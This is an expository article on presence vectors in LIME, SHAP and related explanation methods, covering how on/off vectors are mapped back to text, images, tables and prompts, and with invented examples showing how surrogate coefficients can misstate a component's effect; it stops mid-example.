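# Presence vectors: what on/off explanations can say about a model's real inputs

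## What is a presence vector, and why explain a model through one?

A presence vector is a list of ones and zeros that records which parts of a machine-learning model's input are present (1) and which are absent (0). The parts can be the words of a sentence, patches of an image or value ranges in a table. Several popular methods explain a single prediction by switching parts off, recording the model's outputs and fitting a simple formula to the results. The best known is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). In *Which LIME should I trust?*, a survey of LIME and its many variants, Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025) counted 21,343 papers citing the original LIME paper by January 2025.

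Methods of this kind treat the model, written f, as a black box, which means they use it only by giving it inputs and reading its outputs. The model can therefore be a neural network or a forest of decision trees. The explanations are "local" because each one concerns a single input, written x, and the model's behaviour around it.

### Why not use the model's own inputs?

A text classifier usually represents each word as an embedding, a list of often several hundred numbers, and words with similar uses get similar lists. An image classifier takes three numbers per pixel, one for each colour channel. An analyst could work out exactly how much a diagnosis depends on the 212th number in the embedding of "fever", but the result would not help a doctor.

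In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) started from this mismatch when they introduced LIME. They argued that an explanation has to suit the person who receives it, and that nobody can weigh hundreds of factors at once, so the explanation's variables may need to differ from the model's features. In their opening example, a model predicts flu and the doctor gets a short list of symptoms. Sneezing and headache count towards the diagnosis, "no fatigue" counts against it, and she can check the list against her medical knowledge.

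Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) argue in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, a companion position paper, that building only transparent models, such as short rule lists or linear formulas, does not remove the problem. A transparent model trained on embeddings is still uninterpretable, because the quantities it adds up mean nothing to a reader. They also had a practical reason for keeping the two vocabularies apart. Engineers often replace models and have to choose between candidates that work on quite different inputs. The paper explains how two sentiment classifiers treat the sentence "This is not bad." One is a logistic regression on single words, and the other is a neural network on embeddings of whole sentences. Both explanations are bar charts over the same four words, so a user can compare them directly.

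Readable units also let people without technical training find faults. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out posts. LIME's explanation of one prediction gave weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. A classifier trained on these posts was only 57.3% accurate on a separate set of web pages about the two subjects. The researchers then asked crowd workers to strike out words that looked irrelevant, a judgment the workers could not have made about embedding coordinates, and retrained the classifier without those words. After three rounds, which took just under eleven minutes in all, the resulting classifiers did much better on the web pages.

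### Components, vectors and two translations

A component is one part of the explained input that can be on or off. An input with d components has 2^d presence vectors, which together are called the cube (for three components, they are the corners of an ordinary cube). The explained input is the vector of all ones.

If each word in "This is not bad." is a component, the sentence has four components and sixteen possible presence vectors. The vector (1, 1, 1, 1) represents the full sentence, and (1, 1, 0, 1) represents it with "not" switched off.

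Two translations connect the cube with the model's inputs. The encoding turns a model input into a presence vector, so "This is bad." becomes (1, 1, 0, 1). The reconstruction map, h_x, turns (1, 1, 0, 1) into a text that f can process. It can fill the place of an absent component with a replacement value, such as a mask token or a patch of black pixels. It can also delete a word and leave nothing in its place. If at least one component is off, the result is a masked input. An interpretable representation consists of the choice of components and the rules for translating in both directions.

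The subscript in h_x means that each photograph x has its own reconstruction map, and usually its own set of components. The map has to turn a row of 72 ones back into the exact photograph being explained. The ones contain no picture, so the map keeps a copy of the photograph.

Researchers were explaining complicated models by fitting simple ones to their outputs before LIME; in the 1990s, they were extracting decision trees from neural networks. In *bLIMEy*, Sokol, Santos-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019) attribute LIME's advance to the interpretable representation, which extended the idea from tables to text and images.

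### LIME step by step

1. Choose the components. For text, LIME makes one component of each distinct word, so a word that occurs ten times stays or goes in all ten places. For an image, a segmentation algorithm first cuts the picture into superpixels, contiguous patches of similar colour. For a table, LIME cuts each numerical column into ranges and keeps the ranges in which x lies. Sokol and colleagues give the case of a row with the values 4 and 2, where the first column has cuts at 2 and 7 and the second a cut at 0. The components are then "first value between 2 and 7" and "second value at least 0", and any other row scores 1 or 0 on each.

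2. Draw presence vectors at random. The text version, as Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, describe it, first picks how many words to delete, anything from one to all of them with equal chance, and then picks which. The image version tosses a fair coin for each superpixel, so a typical sample lacks about half of the picture. The default is 5,000 samples for text and 1,000 for images.

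3. Rebuild a masked input from each vector. In text the absent words simply disappear. In images, according to Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, the software by default paints each absent superpixel in its own average colour.

4. Query f on every masked input and record the output. For a classifier this is the probability of one chosen class; other classes need explanations of their own. On a laptop in 2016, explaining a prediction of a thousand-tree forest with 5,000 samples took under three seconds, and explaining one prediction of Google's Inception image network took about ten minutes.

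5. Weight the samples by closeness to x, so that a sentence with one word missing counts for more than a sentence with most of its words missing.

6. Fit a surrogate. The surrogate, written g, is a simple model that predicts f's outputs from the presence vectors. In LIME it is normally linear: a constant plus one number for each component that is on. That number is the component's coefficient.

7. Show the largest coefficients. For text, the user sees the highest-ranking words in one colour if the coefficient is positive and in another if it is negative. For images the usual display highlights the five superpixels with the largest positive coefficients.

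In an example from the original paper, Inception gave a photograph of a dog with an acoustic guitar a probability of 0.32 for "electric guitar", 0.24 for "acoustic guitar" and 0.21 for "Labrador". The superpixels with positive coefficients for "electric guitar" covered the fretboard. Acoustic guitars have one too, so the explanation made the wrong top prediction look reasonable.

### The objective

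Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin define the explanation of x as the solution of a minimisation problem:

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g) ]

G is the family of candidate surrogates, for instance all linear models on the cube. L measures how badly g matches f near x, and π_x defines "near" by weighting each sample. Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. Minimizing L alone might give a g with a coefficient for every word in a long document, which is too many to read, while minimizing Ω alone would always give an empty explanation.

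For linear surrogates the loss is a weighted sum of squared errors over the sampled presence vectors z:

L(f, g, π_x) = Σ π_x(z) · [ f(h_x(z)) − g(z) ]²

(The 2016 paper uses z′ for the presence vector and z for the masked input, and has no symbol for h_x.) Each term squares the difference between f's output on the input rebuilt from one presence vector and g's output on the vector itself.

The weight is an exponential kernel, exp(−D²/σ²), where D is a distance from x and σ sets how fast the weight falls off. In the released text and image software, D is the cosine distance between z and the vector of all ones. When k of the d components are present, D equals 1 − √(k/d), so the weight depends only on how many components are off.

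In the original experiments, the penalty Ω is zero for a surrogate with at most K nonzero coefficients and infinite for any other. An exact solution is intractable, so LIME approximates it in two stages. It first picks K components with Lasso, a form of regression that penalizes the total size of the coefficients and so pushes many of them to exactly zero. It then fits the coefficients of those K by ordinary least squares. According to Mardaoui and Garreau, the default software instead fits the coefficients by ridge regression, which shrinks them slightly without forcing any to zero.

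A small invented case shows what comes out. Suppose a sentiment model gives "This is not bad." a probability of 0.9 of being positive. It gives 0.2 whenever "bad" is present without "not", and 0.5 whenever "bad" is absent; "This" and "is" have no effect. With all sixteen presence vectors at equal weight, to keep the arithmetic short, least squares yields

g(z) = 0.325 + 0.35 · (not) + 0.05 · (bad)

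with zero for the other two words. Both "not" and "bad" get positive coefficients. Ribeiro and his co-authors found the same pattern in their neural network, and explained it by the fact that the two words produce the positive prediction only in conjunction. For the full sentence the surrogate gives 0.725 against the model's 0.9. Fidelity is the term for how closely the surrogate's outputs match the black-box model's on a stated set of inputs, and on these sixteen vectors the surrogate is off by 0.175 every time.

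### SHAP: the same vectors, other weights

A year after LIME, Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that six existing explanation methods, including LIME, share one form, a constant plus an effect for each component that is present. They also showed that only one explanation of this form meets three requirements. The constant and the effects should add up to the model's actual output for x. A component that is missing from x should get no effect. If a model changes so that a component contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its effect should not fall. The effects that meet these requirements are Shapley values, which come from a rule in cooperative game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee call these scores SHAP values. The notation h_x also comes from their paper.

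Their most general way of estimating the scores, Kernel SHAP, is LIME's weighted regression with two changes. The complexity penalty drops out. And the weight of a presence vector with k of d components on becomes

(d − 1) / [ C(d, k) · k · (d − k) ]

where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k components out of d. For a four-word sentence the two weightings compare as follows, with LIME's default kernel width.

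| Words present | Weight in LIME | Weight in Kernel SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0003 | infinite |
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 1 | infinite |

LIME gives steadily more weight to presence vectors closer to the full sentence. Kernel SHAP's weights are symmetric, and they are infinite when every word is on and when every word is off, which forces the surrogate to match f exactly in those two cases. In the invented sentiment example, SHAP gives "not" 0.35 and "bad" 0.05, the same as the equal-weight fit, but the constant becomes 0.5, so the three numbers now add up to 0.9. SHAP's word coefficients start to differ from those of the equal-weight fit once three or more words act together.

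SHAP also fills in absent components in its own way, by averaging over other values they might have taken. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) places SHAP and LIME in a family of 26 methods that quantify influence by simulating the removal of parts of the input. The methods differ in how they remove a part, which output they study and how they summarise the changes. Questions about what it means to switch a component off therefore apply to SHAP as much as to LIME.

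Work on large language models has changed the components more than the procedure. *ContextCite* (2024) explains a statement that a language model has generated from documents in its context. The components are sources within those documents, the samples are drawn uniformly from the cube, and the surrogate is again a sparse linear model fitted with Lasso. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) applies the method to individual tokens, but its surrogate predicts log-odds instead of probabilities because log-odds are a more natural target for a linear formula. Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, use whole sentences of the prompt because, they argue, a single token is ambiguous and a sentence expresses a complete thought. Their method departs from LIME's procedure by using a network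 trained in advance to pick out the influential sentences in one pass, without querying the language model again.

In both LIME and SHAP, the black-box model f accepts sentences, images or rows of a table, while the surrogate g accepts only lists of d ones and zeros. They have no inputs in common, so we can't compare them directly. The difference f(h_x(z)) − g(z) is defined only because the reconstruction map h_x turns z into something f can process. If we change that map, for example by using black patches instead of averaged colours, the outputs that g has to match may change, even though the model, the photograph and the list of components stay the same.

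## How is an on/off vector turned into an input the model can read?

The reconstruction map h_x turns a presence vector into a text, an image or a row of a table, and the encoding does the reverse. Lundberg and Lee put one condition on h_x. It must map the vector of all ones back to the explained input, so h_x(1, 1, …, 1) = x. LIME's maps for text and images meet this condition, but its map for tables generally does not.

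The original papers use the symbol h_x for mappings in opposite directions. In *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2016) wrote x′ = h_x(x), where x′ is the presence vector of x. This made h_x the encoding, and they queried the model at h_x⁻¹(z′). In 2017 they reversed the direction and wrote x = h_x(x′), but their theorem on the Kernel SHAP weights still contains f(h_x⁻¹(z′)). Under the 2017 definition, h_x⁻¹ accepts only model inputs, and z′ is a list of ones and zeros, so the expression makes no sense as written. In such cases, readers can work out which direction h_x is meant to go because whatever is in the brackets after f must be something the model can read.

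Some authors also swap the digits. In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) write 1 for a removed piece of a prompt and 0 for a kept one, so their full prompt is all zeros.

### Text

LIME represents the review "good film, good cast, weak plot" with five components, one for each distinct word: good, film, cast, weak, plot. The vector (0, 1, 1, 1, 1) gives "film, cast, weak plot". No vector gives "good film, cast, weak plot", because one component controls both occurrences of "good". With one component per position, there would be six components and 64 presence vectors instead of 32, and one of those vectors would give that text.

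Five ones show that all five words occur, but not in what order or how often. "Weak film, good plot, good cast" has the same encoding but a different meaning. To reconstruct the original review, the software has to store every place where each word occurs and any preprocessing, such as the reduction of words to their stems.

The information that h_x must restore when it turns an on/off vector into an input depends on the model. A bag-of-words model counts words and ignores their order. For this kind of model, Lundberg and Lee describe an h_x in which a 1 restores the word's original count and a 0 sets it to zero. A network that reads the words in sequence also needs their order.

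Deleting a word can also change the numbers for the remaining words. Mardaoui and Garreau study models that receive text as TF-IDF vectors, in which a word scores high if it is frequent in the document and rare in the whole collection. The software then divides all the scores by the same number so that the vector has length 1. If a document has three distinct words with equal raw scores, each ends up at 1/√3, or about 0.58. Deleting one word sets its score to 0 and raises the other two to 1/√2, or about 0.71, so a single change in the presence vector changes all three of the model's input numbers.

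Text is the easy case in one respect, because text classifiers accept inputs of any length, so the software can remove a word entirely. Sokol and Flach (2024) point out in *Interpretable representations in explainable AI* that this is a property of the classifiers and depends little on the interpretable representation. Designers can also choose components other than single words, such as stems or groups of neighbouring words that carry a meaning together. If "not bad" is one component, "This is not bad." has three components and eight presence vectors, and no masked input contains "bad" without "not".

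### Images

An image network expects a full grid of pixels. Nothing can be deleted from the grid, so h_x has to put something else in the place of an absent region. Garreau and Mardaoui write LIME's rule as

x_u = z_j ξ_u + (1 − z_j) ξ̄_u, for every pixel u in superpixel J_j

In their notation, ξ is the image to explain and x is the masked input given to the model. The value of pixel u in the original image is ξ_u. J_j is the set of pixels that make up superpixel j, and z_j is the entry for that superpixel in the presence vector. The replacement image ξ̄ is the same size as ξ and supplies the values for absent regions. If z_j is 1, the second term is zero and the pixel keeps its original value. If z_j is 0, the first term is zero and the pixel takes its value from ξ̄. For a colour image, the rule applies separately to the red, green and blue values.

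When a superpixel is off, LIME by default replaces each of its pixels with the superpixel's average colour. For example, if a superpixel has four grey pixels with brightness 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6, all four become 0.4. The user can instead choose one colour for the whole replacement image. If that colour is black, the four pixels become 0.

An algorithm called quickshift creates the superpixels by grouping pixels according to three colour values and two position coordinates. Every pixel belongs to exactly one superpixel, so each presence vector determines exactly one image if the software has stored the original pixels, the superpixel each one belongs to and the replacement image.

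LIME never needs to encode a new image, because it draws the presence vectors first and builds the images from them. An encoding would have to compare an image with the stored original, region by region. A second photograph of the same dog, taken half a step to the left, would match the stored pixels almost nowhere and come out as a row of zeros or close to it. Even among masked versions of the original, the vector is not always recoverable. If a superpixel has a perfectly even colour, its average equals every one of its pixels, and the image is the same whether the switch is on or off. (Replacement colours can also distort the model's output, which is a separate problem.)

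### Tables

The columns of a table are often readable already, but it isn't obvious what it means for a number to be absent. Tabular explainers usually cut a numeric column into ranges, or bins, and count the component as present if the value falls in the same bin as the explained row. Sokol and Flach use the example of a food product with 70 g of sugar per 100 g. With cuts at 40 and 80, 55 g becomes 1 because it is in the same bin as 70 g, while 30 g and 95 g become 0. The simplest rule would be to require exactly 70 g, but then 69 g would be absent just like 0 g and 100 g, and few people think about sugar that way. For a column of categories, such as country of origin, 1 means the same category as in the explained row and 0 means any other.

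When the software converts the vector back into an input, a 1 stands for the bin from 40 to 80, and the software has to pick a number within it. A 0 could stand for either of two bins, one below 40 and one from 80 upwards, so the software has to choose one at random and then draw a number from it.

Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, set out the default procedure in detail:

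1. LIME cuts each numerical column at the quartiles of the training data, which gives four bins with about a quarter of the data in each. It records the mean and the variance of the data in every bin.
2. To make a new row, it picks one of the four bins in each column, all with equal chance.
3. It draws a value from a bell curve with that bin's mean and variance, cut off at the edges of the bin. *Explaining the Explainer* (2020) gives this step the name "un-discretization".
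4. It writes 1 in the presence vector if the bin is the one that holds the explained row's value, and 0 otherwise.

LIME for tables starts from a choice of bins rather than a presence vector, and derives both the row and the vector from that choice. This is because, as Sokol and colleagues explain, if the software tossed a separate coin for every bin, a single value could end up in two bins at once.

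The procedure redraws a value even where the vector has a 1. A new row whose vector is all ones falls in the same bins as the explained row but has different numbers, so Lundberg and Lee's condition fails. A column with four bins is on in only a quarter of the samples on average, whereas a superpixel in an image is on in half.

Because of the draw, two queries with the same presence vector can return different outputs. Other researchers had reported that LIME's explanations varied from run to run, but they had not found all the causes. Sokol and colleagues identified the draw as one cause.

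SHAP replaces the single draw with an average. Lundberg and Lee define h_x to produce a row with gaps where components are absent. Most models cannot process gaps, so SHAP uses the model's expected output given the columns that are present. This expectation is hard to compute exactly, but two assumptions make it easier. If the columns are independent, the software can fill the gaps with values from other rows, whatever the present columns contain. If the model is also linear, the software can fill each gap with the column's average and query the model once.

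The second shortcut can fail badly. Suppose a model outputs 1 for products with more than 80 g of sugar and 0 for all others, and suppose half of the products contain 0 g and half contain 100 g. The expected output with sugar absent is 0.5, but the output for the average product, with 50 g, is 0.

An older method in Lundberg and Lee's family, Shapley regression values, needs no replacement values because it retrains the model without the absent columns. With ten columns, this requires training 1,024 models, one for each subset. The explanation then describes the set of retrained models, whereas LIME and Kernel SHAP query only the model in use.

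### What the three maps have in common, and where they differ

Sokol and Flach compare interpretable representations by three properties. A translation is deterministic if the same starting point always gives the same result. It is one-to-one if different starting points always give different results, and many-to-one if some give the same result. The third property is whether a representation is valid for only one input or can be reused for others.

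| | Text | Images | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| From input to vector | deterministic | deterministic | deterministic |
| From vector to input | deterministic | deterministic | random |
| Correspondence | one-to-one | one-to-one | many-to-one |
| Valid for | one text | one image | bins: the whole table; vectors: one combination of bins |

The entries for text and images assume a fixed way of splitting the input and a fixed replacement. They also hold only among the masked versions of one input, because different inputs can share a vector. The two film reviews with the same five words do, as do any two images that match the stored original in no region. For tables, the 2024 account correctly describes the encoding as many-to-one. This corrects a 2019 description by Sokol and colleagues, who called it a one-to-one correspondence whose inverse is ill-defined. That description contradicts itself,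 since a one-to-one correspondence always has an inverse.

It is common practice to compute the bins once and reuse them for every row. Sokol and Flach object that an explanation of one row should use bins that suit the neighbourhood of that row. They liken reuse to cutting one photograph into superpixels and laying the outlines over unrelated photographs. The comparison is a little harsh. The third column contains sugar in every row, whereas the pixel in the top left corner may show sky in one photograph and a sofa in the next. Their underlying complaint is sound, though, because cuts that divide the whole table into equal quarters may lie nowhere near the point where the model's output changes. (One alternative is to learn the cuts from those outputs.)

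Because the bins are reused, LIME's explanation depends on the explained row only through the bins its values fall into, as Garreau and von Luxburg derive mathematically. With the cuts at 40 and 80, products with 41 g and 79 g of sugar get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise, if they fall into the same bins in every other column. A product with 81 g may get a completely different one.

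### Sixty-four boxes, eight vectors

Three numerical columns with four bins each divide the space of possible rows into 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 boxes. Three switches allow only 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 presence vectors. The boxes are spread over the vectors very unevenly:

| Columns in the explained row's bin | Presence vectors | Boxes per vector | Boxes in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 111 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 110, 101, 011 | 3 | 9 |
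| 1 | 100, 010, 001 | 9 | 27 |
| 0 | 000 | 27 | 27 |

The vector 000 covers 27 boxes because each of the three columns has three other bins, and 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. LIME picks every box with equal probability, so about 42% of its samples have the vector 000 and fewer than 2% have 111. With ten columns, there are 1,048,576 boxes but only 1,024 vectors. The all-zero vector covers 59,049 boxes, and only about one sample in a million falls in the same box as the row LIME is explaining.

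The conversion loses information in two steps. Binning removes the difference between values in the same bin, such as 41 g and 79 g. Sokol and Flach accept this loss because it produces categories that a person can understand. Turning the bins into on/off switches then removes the differences among all the bins that don't contain the explained row. Sokol and Flach consider this step much more damaging because it can discard distinctions that the bins had captured correctly.

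Suppose a model's output depends only on sugar: it is 0.1 below 40 g, 0.5 from 40 g to 80 g, and 0.9 from 80 g up. Three bins describe this model perfectly. For the product with 70 g, a 1 means the middle bin and a 0 can mean either outer bin, where the output is 0.1 or 0.9. LIME picks the two outer bins equally often, so the average output for a 0 is 0.5, the same as the output for a 1. The linear surrogate therefore gives sugar a coefficient of zero, even though nothing else affects the output.

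Finer bins would not fix the explanation. Only the two edges of the explained row's own bin affect its presence vectors, because merging the other bins removes every cut further out. Sokol and Flach conclude that using more than three bins per column is not necessarily an improvement.

### Drawing the rows first

For tables, the software can avoid converting vectors back into rows at random. Sokol and colleagues proposed the method in 2019, and Sokol and Flach recommend it again. The software draws complete rows in the original columns, queries the model on them, and only then encodes each row as a presence vector. It keeps a list that pairs every row with its vector, so it never has to make up a row to match a vector. The list serves the same purpose as the stored pixels for an image and the stored skeleton for a text.

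The order cannot be reversed for text and images, because random characters or pixels do not form sentences or photographs. For tables, the main drawback of reversing it is that the user needs a good way of drawing rows. When LIME draws bins, it covers every combination of them, and comparing each sample's bins with those of the explained row relates the sample to that row. Rows drawn in the original columns are not related to the explained row in this way. They may lie far from it, or all lie in a region where the model gives the same answer, in which case the surrogate has no differences to fit.

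Sokol and colleagues illustrated the problem with the Iris data, a standard set of flower measurements from three species. They trained a random forest to tell the species apart and used several sampling methods to draw 150 points around one flower. Some methods had trouble reaching the nearest boundary between species when the flower was far from it. Sokol and colleagues therefore recommend methods designed to sample locally, such as Growing Spheres.

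The gain is also limited. The rows are still a random sample, and Sokol and colleagues note that the only way to get the same explanation twice is to fix the random seed. If somebody supplies a presence vector without a row, the software still has to draw values. Boxes are still merged, so two rows on the list can have the vector 000 and very different outputs, but the surrogate can give them only one prediction.

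### Parts of a prompt

For language models, the components are often sentences of the prompt or documents retrieved by a search system. *ContextCite* deletes the sentences that are off and joins the rest, as do Rezaee and colleagues, who adapt LIME to prompts as a baseline. The method then records the probability the model assigns to its original answer given the shortened prompt, without generating a new answer. This gives one number per presence vector. In one *ContextCite* example, the context has 98 sentences and therefore about 3 × 10²⁹ presence vectors. A sample of 32 was enough for a close fit because only two sentences had much effect on the answer.

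Deletion can change the meaning of the remaining text. If a text introduces John, then Charlie, and continues with "He sometimes visits San Francisco", deleting the sentence about Charlie makes "he" refer to John. Deletion also does not remove what the model learned in training. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) point out in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* that a passage that supports the answer can score close to zero for this reason.

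Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, replace an absent component with a mask token instead of closing the gap. Masking "never" in "Her acting never fails to impress" turns a sentiment model's score from positive to negative. Their method looks for groups of components that act together and can handle about 1,000 components. With that many components, the choice of presence vectors matters more than it does for a short review, because each vector requires a call to a large model. *ProxySPEX* (2025) reduces the number of calls by using the fact that when a large group of components matters jointly, smaller groups within it usually matter too. Pan, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), in *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization*, use earlier results to choose the next vector, and report up to 30% fewer queries.

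Liaw and colleagues also allow values between 0 and 1, so that a token can be partly off. This is straightforward for images, since a z_j of 0.5 in Garreau and Mardaoui's formula blends the original region equally with its replacement. Text can't contain half a word in this way, so Liaw and colleagues weaken the token inside the model by reducing other tokens' attention to it. They note that there is no consensus on how to implement partial removal. Their method requires access to the model's internal computations, so someone who can only send prompts and read outputs can't use it.

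## What does a coefficient of the surrogate measure?

LIME fits its surrogate to the reconstruction map and the model combined. Written as one function, the surrogate's target is

F(z) = f(h_x(z))

F has one value for each presence vector, so it has eight values for a three-word text. Those values are the only information about f that the regression uses. Two models that agree on the eight masked texts therefore get the same explanation, however much they differ on other texts. For tabular data, where h_x draws values at random, F(z) is the average output over the draws, because least squares fits averages.

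A linear surrogate reduces the 2^d values of F to d coefficients and a constant. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023) write this reduction as a matrix multiplication in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*. Each component's coefficient is a weighted sum of the 2^d outputs, and the weights depend on the explanation method, not on the model. LIME, Shapley values and deleting one component at a time differ only in those weights, provided they switch components off in the same way. What a coefficient measures therefore depends on how the method weights the outputs.

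### The value that the coefficients settle on

LIME's coefficients vary from run to run because the software samples the cube at random. Garreau and von Luxburg for tables, Mardaoui and Garreau for text and Garreau and Mardaoui for images worked out the values on which they settle as the sample grows. The formula is simplest for images, where each component is on with a chance of one half. If all samples also have equal weight, the coefficient of component j tends to

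β_j = 2 ( E[f | z_j = 1] − E[f] )

E[f] is the model's average output over all masked inputs, and E[f | z_j = 1] is its average over those in which component j is on. Component j is on in half of the masked inputs and off in the other half, so E[f] lies midway between the averages of the two halves. Doubling the difference between E[f | z_j = 1] and E[f] therefore gives the difference between those two averages. The coefficient is thus the average output with component j on minus the average output with it off, where both averages are taken over all combinations of the other components.

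Game theorists call this quantity the Banzhaf value, a measure of a voter's power. Covert and colleagues describe the link between the surrogate's coefficients and Banzhaf values, and *Kernel Banzhaf* (2024) uses it to estimate Banzhaf values by running a regression on a small sample of subsets.

The convergence theorems guarantee little at realistic sample sizes. For images, the number of samples they require grows with d⁷ · e^(4/ν²), where d is the number of superpixels and ν is the width of the kernel that weights the samples. With 60 superpixels and the default width of 0.25, that factor alone is about 10⁴⁰, while LIME draws only 1,000 samples by default. But when Garreau and Mardaoui ran LIME five times on a handwritten digit with 1,000 samples, the coefficients came out close to the predicted limits.

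The limit is also linear in f, so the explanation of a sum of two models is the sum of their explanations, and the explanation of a random forest is the average of its trees' explanations. Linearity makes simple models easy to analyse because one can explain each part separately. It also means that a component's effects in different parts of a model can cancel. The theorems leave out the small ridge penalty and the optional step in which LIME first selects K components.

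### "Not bad honestly"

The table lists all eight outputs of an invented sentiment model for the three-word review "not bad honestly", arranged to show how the word "bad" changes the output in each setting.

| Other words present | Output without "bad" | Output with "bad" | Effect of adding "bad" |
|---|---|---|---|
| not, honestly | 0.40 | 0.80 | +0.40 |
| not | 0.40 | 0.78 | +0.38 |
| honestly | 0.50 | 0.10 | −0.40 |
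| none | 0.50 | 0.10 | −0.40 |

The average output is 0.445 with "bad" and 0.450 without it, so its coefficient is −0.005. For "not" the averages are 0.595 and 0.300, and for "honestly" 0.450 and 0.445. With equal weights, the surrogate is

g(z) = 0.300 + 0.295 · (not) − 0.005 · (bad) + 0.005 · (honestly)

Deleting "bad" from the review halves the model's output, from 0.80 to 0.40, but the surrogate predicts a tiny rise, from 0.595 to 0.600. A reader of this explanation would wrongly conclude that "bad" hardly matters. The coefficient is the average of the word's true effects in the four settings, which are strongly positive next to "not" and strongly negative otherwise, so they nearly cancel.

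The surrogate's R², the share of the variation in the eight outputs that it reproduces, is about 0.36, and this poor fit is some warning. LIME's usual display of coloured words doesn't show R², and how far a good fit would justify claims about the model is a separate question.

A formula called the Möbius transform makes the cancellation visible. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) recommends it as a way to separate pure interactions from the effects of single components:

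m(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) · F(T), summed over all subsets T of S

Here S and T are sets of words, |S| is the number of words in S, and F(T) is the output when only the words in T are present. For "bad" alone the formula gives 0.10 − 0.50 = −0.40. For the pair "not" and "bad" it gives 0.78 − 0.40 − 0.10 + 0.50 = 0.78, which is the output that the two words produce together beyond what each adds by itself. The equal-weight surrogate credits each word with half of the pair's effect, or 0.39. Added to −0.40, this leaves almost nothing for "bad". (The remaining 0.005 comes from a small interaction of all three words.)

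Shapley values do no better here. They are 0.297 for "not", −0.003 for "bad" and 0.007 for "honestly". With a constant of 0.50, they add up to 0.80, the model's output for the full review, whereas the four numbers of the equal-weight surrogate add up to 0.595. But as *InstaSHAP* (2025) describes, the Shapley value also divides each pure interaction evenly among its members, so "bad" again gets half of the 0.78 interaction. The Shapley values therefore account for the whole output but give almost no credit to "bad", even though removing it would halve the output.

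Merging "not" and "bad" into one component gives it a coefficient of 0.29, the sum of the two words' separate coefficients. This is a general property of Banzhaf values, and Covert and colleagues note that Shapley values lack it. R² rises to 0.999 because the two words are now kept or removed together.

### Credit for a joint effect

Garreau and Mardaoui studied a shape detector whose output consists entirely of one interaction. It returns 1 if every pixel of a fixed shape is brighter than a threshold, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the shape is fully lit in the explained image and spreads over p superpixels, and turning a superpixel off makes it black. The detector then returns 1 only if all p superpixels are on. When a given one of them is on, the other p − 1 are all on with probability 2^(1−p), and when it is off, the output is always 0. With equal weights, each of the p superpixels therefore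 gets the coefficient 2^(1−p), and all others get 0.

The published paper gives two versions of this number. The caption of the experiment's figure has the correct one, 1/2^(p−1). A sentence in the main text has 1/2^p, which would give a shape inside a single superpixel a coefficient of one half, but the paper derives 1 for that case.

In the analysis, LIME picks out the right superpixels, and Garreau and Mardaoui describe the importance as evenly divided among them. But the total importance they share shrinks as their number, p, grows. The table compares four scores for a model that returns 1 when p components are all present and 0 otherwise.

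| Components required (p) | Drop when one is deleted | Shapley value | LIME for images | LIME for long texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.2 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.008 | 0.07 |

Both LIME columns assume equal sample weights. With eight superpixels, only about four of 1,000 random images contain the complete shape, so the estimate depends on very few informative samples. The last column is 6/((p+1)(p+2)), which follows from Mardaoui and Garreau's approximations for long documents. The shares fall more slowly for text because LIME often samples texts with nearly all their words but very rarely samples images with nearly all their superpixels.

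The error can also go the other way. Mardaoui and Garreau explain a small decision tree that returns 1 if a review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything". As a formula it is

food + about · everything − food · about · everything

Linearity lets us read the coefficients off the last column of the table, with 0.3 for an interaction of three words. "Food" gets 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, and the other two words get 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 each. In 100 runs on a Yelp review with 35 distinct words, using LIME's default settings, the coefficients agreed with the theory, and the word nearest the root of the tree had the largest one. Mardaoui and Garreau count this as a success, and it is one for finding the words that the tree uses. But the review contains all three words, so deleting just one of them leaves the output at 1. Deleting "food" therefore has no effect despite its coefficient of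 0.7, which is the reverse of what happened with "bad", whose coefficient was near zero although deleting it had a large effect.

### The replacement value inside the coefficient

Interactions are not the only source of trouble. A purely linear image model has none, and its coefficients still depend on something other than the model and the photograph. Such a model multiplies each pixel value x_u by a weight w_u and adds up the results. LIME's rule for masked images can be rewritten as

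x_u = ξ̄_u + z_j (ξ_u − ξ̄_u)

where ξ_u is the original value of the pixel and ξ̄_u its replacement value. Putting this into the model gives

F(z) = Σ_u w_u ξ̄_u + Σ_j z_j · [ Σ_{u in J_j} w_u (ξ_u − ξ̄_u) ]

The first sum is the model's output for the replacement image and does not depend on z. The rest is already a linear function of the presence vector, so the surrogate can match F exactly, and the coefficient of superpixel J_j has to be the expression in square brackets:

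β_j = Σ_{u in J_j} w_u (ξ_u − ξ̄_u)

Since the fit is exact on every sample, the kernel width has no influence on the result.

Consider a superpixel of four bright pixels, each with the value 0.9 and the weight 1. It contributes 3.6 to the model's output.

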